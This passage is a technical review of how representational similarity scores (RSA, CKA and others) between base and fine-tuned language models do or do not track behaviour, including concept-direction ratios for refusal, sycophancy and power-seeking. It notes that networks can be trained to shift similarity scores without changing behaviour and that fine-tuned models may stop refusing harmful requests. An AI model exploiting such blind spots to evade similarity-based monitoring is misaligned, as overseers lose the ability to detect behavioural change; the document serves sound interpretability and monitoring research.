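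Ding and colleagues used only ordinary MNLI text to measure each copy's distance from the copy that did best on the trick questions, then correlated these distances with the gaps in accuracy on those questions. Averaged over the 12 layers, the rank correlation was 0.57 for PWCCA, 0.55 for Procrustes and 0.46 for CKA. Distances measured on ordinary sentences therefore partly predict differences in accuracy on the trick questions, though even a correlation of 0.57 leaves about two thirds of the variation in the ranks unexplained.

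The link was much weaker among 100 smaller BERT models that differed in both pretraining and fine-tuning seeds. The correlations were 0.20 to 0.24 for accuracy on an antonym test and 0.03 to 0.12 for accuracy on a numerical reasoning test.

### RSA in the ReSi benchmark

*ReSi*, the benchmark by Klabunde and colleagues, does include RSA. Its language part uses BERT, ALBERT and SmolLM2-1.7B, each fine-tuned on film-review sentiment and on MNLI. Its six tests ask whether a measure reflects:

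- differences in accuracy between models trained with different seeds
- differences in the probabilities those models give to each answer
- how many of the training labels were random
- how far a model relies on a shortcut planted in the training data
- how much the training text had been altered to make the model robust
- how far apart two layers of one model are

The table gives results for BERT on film reviews, using the classifier token. For comparison, it includes the ranks of CKA and Jaccard similarity (a measure of neighbour overlap) among the 24 measures.

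| Test | RSA result | RSA rank | CKA rank | Jaccard rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | −0.23 | 18 | 10 (tied) | 4 |
| Answer probabilities | 0.44 | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| Random labels | 0.48 | 11 (tied) | 7 (tied) | 20 |
| Shortcut | 0.47 | 7 | 13 | 1 (tied) |
| Altered text | 0.61 | 2 (tied) | 2 (tied) | 12 |
| Layer distance | 0.96 | 8 (tied) | 8 (tied) | 8 (tied) |

RSA's rank ranges from 2nd to 18th, and Jaccard similarity's from joint 1st to 20th. Over all the language models and tests, CKA ranks first, while RSA does not stand out. Klabunde and colleagues recommend CKA or distance correlation (another measure based on pairwise distances) for language models, but they advise choosing a measure to suit the difference one wants to find. For example, RSA was a better choice than CKA for the planted shortcut in BERT.

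The results for accuracy and answer probabilities are rank correlations, and a positive value means that models with more similar representations behave more similarly. RSA's correlation for accuracy, −0.23, is not statistically significant. Accuracy is also a crude measure of behaviour, because two models can both be right 92% of the time and make different mistakes. Answer probabilities capture such differences, and RSA's correlation for them was 0.44. The 45 pairs in both tests come from the same ten models, so the correlations are less certain than they would be with 45 independent pairs.

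The result for random labels, shortcuts and altered text is the area under a precision-recall curve. It equals 1 if every pair of models trained the same way is more similar than every pair trained differently. With five groups of five models, guessing would give about 0.17. RSA's 0.47 for shortcuts is therefore well above chance but too low to identify reliably which models share a shortcut.

None of these tests compares a fine-tuned model with its own base model, and all except the layer test use only the last hidden layer. *ReSi* therefore gives little evidence about whether a drop in similarity at layer 6 or 9 reflects a change in behaviour.

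### Lower similarity with the same behaviour

A score can fall a long way without any loss of function. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, prove this for a simple change in which some of the stimuli all move the same distance in the same direction. Let ρ be the share of stimuli that stay in place, $\bar x_S$ their average activation after centring, and γ the participation ratio of the original layer. As the others move further away, linear CKA between the old and new layers approaches

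$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho} \cdot \frac{\lVert \bar x_S \rVert^2}{\text{mean}\,\lVert x \rVert^2} \cdot \sqrt{\gamma}$$

They tested this on two clouds of 10,000 points, each filling a cube in 1,000 dimensions, with a narrow gap between the cubes. Moving one cloud away from the other leaves every distance within each cloud unchanged, and a flat boundary still separates the two. But CKA soon fell below 0.2, and the formula gives a limit of 0.11. RSA with squared Euclidean distances would fall to about 0.10, because the gap between the clouds eventually determines all the variation in the distances.

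Moving the representation of a single stimulus can bring CKA close to zero. For example, if a layer's vectors for 10,000 stimuli have a participation ratio of 100, moving one vector of typical length far enough lowers CKA to about 0.001.

Davari and colleagues also trained an image classifier to change its CKA scores. One part of the training loss kept the outputs close to the original ones, and another pushed the scores between all pairs of layers towards a chosen pattern. The original network was 85.9% accurate. Accuracy was 85.5% when all the layers were made to look alike and 85.4% when they were all made to look different. It was 85.5% when the grid of scores was made to resemble a Christmas tree and 85.7% when it was made to resemble a carrot. In the network whose layers had become alike, they found that part of a single class had moved far away from all the other images.

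These experiments show what can happen in image classifiers, and Davari and colleagues accept that the problem may never arise in many applications. A large shift would also have side effects in a transformer's residual stream, because normalisation would then shrink the rest of the stimulus's representation before it reaches the next layer.

How much this weakens the four-step argument depends on whether "computes something different" refers to a model's internal steps or to its behaviour. The altered classifiers passed different activations from layer to layer, so their internal steps had changed. But they gave nearly the same answers, so a researcher could not infer a change in behaviour from the scores.

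### Different behaviour with the same similarity

Two models can also behave differently despite a perfect similarity score. Suppose a model classifies reviews by answering "positive" or "negative" and has separate embedding and unembedding matrices. Swapping the rows for those two words in the unembedding matrix reverses the model's verdict on every review. The RSA score between the original and modified models on those reviews is still exactly 1 at every layer, because the swap takes effect after the last activation.

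*The Geometry of Updates* proves a related result about learning. Two tasks use the same network and texts, but the first has labels 1 and 2, while the second has labels 3 and 4. The output layer has a row for each of the four labels, and each task sets the probabilities of the other task's labels to zero.

For one text, the gradient that training sends to the output layer is the product of the activation *a* and an error vector *e*, the predicted probabilities minus the correct answer. If the correct label in the first task is 1 and the model gives it a probability of 0.6, the error is (−0.4, 0.4, 0, 0). An error in the second task might be (0, 0, 0.3, −0.3). The inner product of two gradients *g* and *g′* is

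$$g \cdot g' = (a \cdot a')\,(e \cdot e')$$

The product is always zero here because the errors never overlap. The paper compares tasks by their Fisher alignment, which averages the squares of these products over pairs of texts and scales the result so that a task compared with itself scores 1. The two tasks therefore have an alignment of 0. But their activations are identical, so RSA, CKA and every other measure that uses only activations must give the same score as when a layer is compared with itself.

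This result is less surprising than it first appears, because separate labels guarantee it. A more natural example uses Llama-3.1-8B on tasks with the same prompts but different words as labels. The aim was to choose the source task whose low-rank adapter would transfer best to a new task. Choosing by activations alone was correct 20% of the time, no better than guessing, while choosing by estimated Fisher alignment was correct 66.7% of the time. When the tasks differed in subject matter instead, methods based on activations were competitive.

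The theorem means that a similarity score of 1 cannot guarantee that further training will affect two models in the same way. It doesn't show how often fine-tuning changes behaviour without changing the activations, because it is about how two tasks would train one output layer.

### Features with unequal weight

Even when a new behaviour leaves a trace in the activations, the trace may be too small to affect the score. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) discusses a small network that learned two yes-or-no features of a list of binary inputs. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The network had one output for each feature and got both right on every test example. In the layer just before the output, the easy feature accounted for more than 50% of the variance and the hard one for about 5%.

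RSA can miss a new ability that fine-tuning adds. Suppose a layer of the base model has 50 units of variance in one yes-or-no feature and another 45 units spread evenly over 45 other directions. Fine-tuning adds a second yes-or-no feature with 5 units of variance and changes nothing else. With squared Euclidean distances, the RSA score between the two versions of the layer is 0.995, even if the new feature determines half of the model's answers.

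The order of learning explains part of the gap. In the original experiments in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, training the network on the hard feature first narrowed the gap, although the easy feature still had more variance. The easy feature also kept gaining variance long after the network had learned it, especially while the network was learning the hard one.

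Another cause is that a network can compute a hard feature in several ways that are not linear transformations of one another, so two networks that both learned it may have quite different activations. This helps to explain why a network trained on both features looked very similar to networks trained only on the easy one and very different from those trained only on the hard one.

A fine-tuned language model learned its pretraining features first, so the features that fine-tuning adds may start at a similar disadvantage. But this is an extrapolation from much smaller networks, and training a classifier can make its classes dominate the last layers.

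### Layers that change and layers that matter

Li and colleagues tested whether a task depends on the layers that fine-tuning changes most. They applied edge attribution patching to their fine-tuned GPT-2, Qwen2 and Llama models. This method treats attention heads and feed-forward blocks as nodes in a graph, with edges where one feeds into another. For each edge, it estimates how much the model's preference for the correct answer would change if the edge carried activations from a corrupted text, such as a review with its sentiment words masked.

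The estimate multiplies the change in activation by the gradient. This is only an approximation, so it was checked by replacing the activations themselves. Corrupting the 400 highest-ranked edges reduced task performance by 79 to 86%, compared with 44 to 67% for 400 random edges, so the method finds important edges, but many others matter too.

The important edges were concentrated in a few layers, which were often not the layers that changed most. Li and colleagues conclude that the size of a change is only weakly correlated with causal importance, but they report no correlation coefficient, so the evidence is weaker than it sounds. Their main comparison also uses changes in attention patterns, and the CKA profiles, which drop in the late layers, appear only in an appendix.

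A more basic reason for the mismatch is that edge attribution shows which parts the fine-tuned model uses, and these can also include parts that fine-tuning left alone. Suppose layer 5 of the base model already recognises negation. Corrupting that layer would ruin a sentiment classifier's answers, even though fine-tuning never had to change the layer. The attribution results are good evidence that a model's new ability does not lie only in the layers with low similarity scores, but weaker evidence that the changes in those layers are unimportant. Testing whether they are unimportant would require undoing them.

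Li and colleagues used an intervention to study a related question, why training on one task harms performance on another. They froze the components that two tasks share while fine-tuning Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2-0.5B on the first task. In all nine comparisons, the models performed better on the second task than after ordinary fine-tuning, by 2 to 84%. The study did not test freezing an equal number of randomly chosen components, so freezing any components might reduce forgetting, not just the shared ones.

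### Measuring a chosen direction

Similarity to the base model can track behaviour closely when researchers choose in advance what to measure. Elcock and colleagues did this for seven concepts, including refusal, sycophancy and power-seeking. For each concept, they collected pairs of texts that differ in whether they show the behaviour, and took the average activation of each group at the final input token. They used the layer where the two groups were easiest to separate. Their measure is

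$$\frac{\lVert \mu_{\text{pos}} - \mu_{\text{neg}} \rVert_{\text{fine-tuned}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{pos}} - \mu_{\text{neg}} \rVert_{\text{base}}}$$

where $\mu_{\text{pos}}$ and $\mu_{\text{neg}}$ are the averages with and without the behaviour. The "base" here is the instruction-tuned model before training on mathematics or programming. A ratio below 1 means that the two groups have moved closer together.

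Changes in this ratio correlated with changes in behavioural test results for all seven concepts. The correlation was strongest for power-seeking (−0.95) and weakest for coordination with other AI systems (0.57). For refusal, it was 0.81.

The negative sign makes the result harder to use for monitoring, because a tool would need to know the sign in advance. Elcock and colleagues suggest that the direction may represent the absence of the behaviour, or that the behavioural score may be reversed, and both are plausible. Judging by the confidence intervals, there are only about 20 data points per concept, and several of the trained models share a starting model or a training set, so the true uncertainty is probably larger than the intervals show.

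A measure like this improves on RSA by using stimuli that differ in the behaviour of interest and leaving out variation irrelevant to the concept. Suppose a concept splits the stimuli in half and accounts for 1% of the variance in a layer, with the rest spread evenly over 100 directions. If fine-tuning halves the distance between the two groups, the ratio falls to 0.5, but the RSA score with squared Euclidean distances stays at 0.999.

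The same study shows how a more general distance can mislead. Some behaviours, such as sycophancy, got worse early in supervised fine-tuning and then partly recovered. The activations kept moving away from those of the starting model throughout, so anyone judging by that distance would have concluded that these behaviours were still getting worse.

The ratio also has limitations. If training shrank all activations by 10%, the ratio would fall to 0.9 for every concept, but the RSA score would not change. The ratio would stay at 1 if a concept's direction rotated, even if later layers could no longer use the concept. It also ignores the spread within each group, which affects how easy the groups are to tell apart, and it can't detect changes in concepts the researcher didn't measure.

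RSA can also be more targeted. Comparing the models only on harmful requests and similarly worded harmless ones, using a hypothesis matrix that encodes the distinction, would concentrate the score on refusal. Holmström and colleagues' multilingual comparison fits this pattern, since neighbour overlap predicted transfer far better than CKA did.

### Experiments that test the remaining steps

Elcock and colleagues did not alter the activations to see whether behaviour changed, so their correlations could arise from a common cause, such as longer training, that shifts both. Lampinen and colleagues favour a stricter standard from the philosophy of neuroscience, under which a pattern counts as representing something if one can reliably decode that thing from the pattern and if altering the pattern changes behaviour as expected. After using a similarity profile to identify a layer, researchers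 can test one or both parts of this standard with several follow-up experiments.

| Experiment | Question | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Probing | Is the information still available at this layer? | The model may not use it |
| Freezing | Can the model learn the task without changing this layer? | Other layers can compensate |
| Swapping layers | Does the behaviour depend on this layer's new weights? | The layers may no longer fit together |
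| Patching activations | Does this part of the activation carry the behaviour? | The altered activation may be unlike any the model normally produces |

Probing tests whether a change in the arrangement has destroyed or added information. In Merchant and colleagues' BERT models, it had destroyed little.

Freezing layers during fine-tuning tests whether they need to change for the model to learn the task. If a model with frozen upper layers reaches the same accuracy, those layers did not have to change. But the model may have learned the task in a different way, so the result does not show what changes in the upper layers contribute when they are not frozen.

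Swapping layers answers that question because it undoes one change at a time in the trained model. Liu and colleagues did this by restoring the original weights in a few neighbouring layers. Researchers can also build a series of hybrids that take the embeddings and bottom *L* layers from the fine-tuned model and the remaining layers from the base model. Suppose the RSA score falls sharply at layer 11, but every hybrid with *L* of 6 or more shows the new behaviour. Changes to the embeddings and bottom six layers are then enough to produce that behaviour, and the drop at layer 11 is either a consequence of those changes or unrelated to the behaviour.

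A hybrid that fails to show the behaviour is harder to interpret. The base model's upper layers never trained on activations from the fine-tuned layers below, so a mismatch could break the behaviour even if the lower layers have everything needed to produce it. Testing the opposite hybrid, with base layers at the bottom and fine-tuned layers on top, helps narrow down the cause. If that hybrid shows the behaviour, the fine-tuned upper layers are sufficient. If neither hybrid does, the behaviour probably depends on changes in both halves, or the mismatch is too severe for the test to work.

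Patching the whole residual stream after layer *L*, at every token, gives the same result as one of these hybrids. Patching is more informative when it replaces something smaller, such as one token position, one attention head or one direction. To test Elcock and colleagues' refusal result, a researcher could take a supervised model that has stopped refusing some harmful requests and replace only the part of its activations along the refusal direction with the original model's values. If refusals return, and changing the activations by the same amount along a random direction doesn't restore them, the shift along the refusal direction is at least part of the reason the model stopped refusing.
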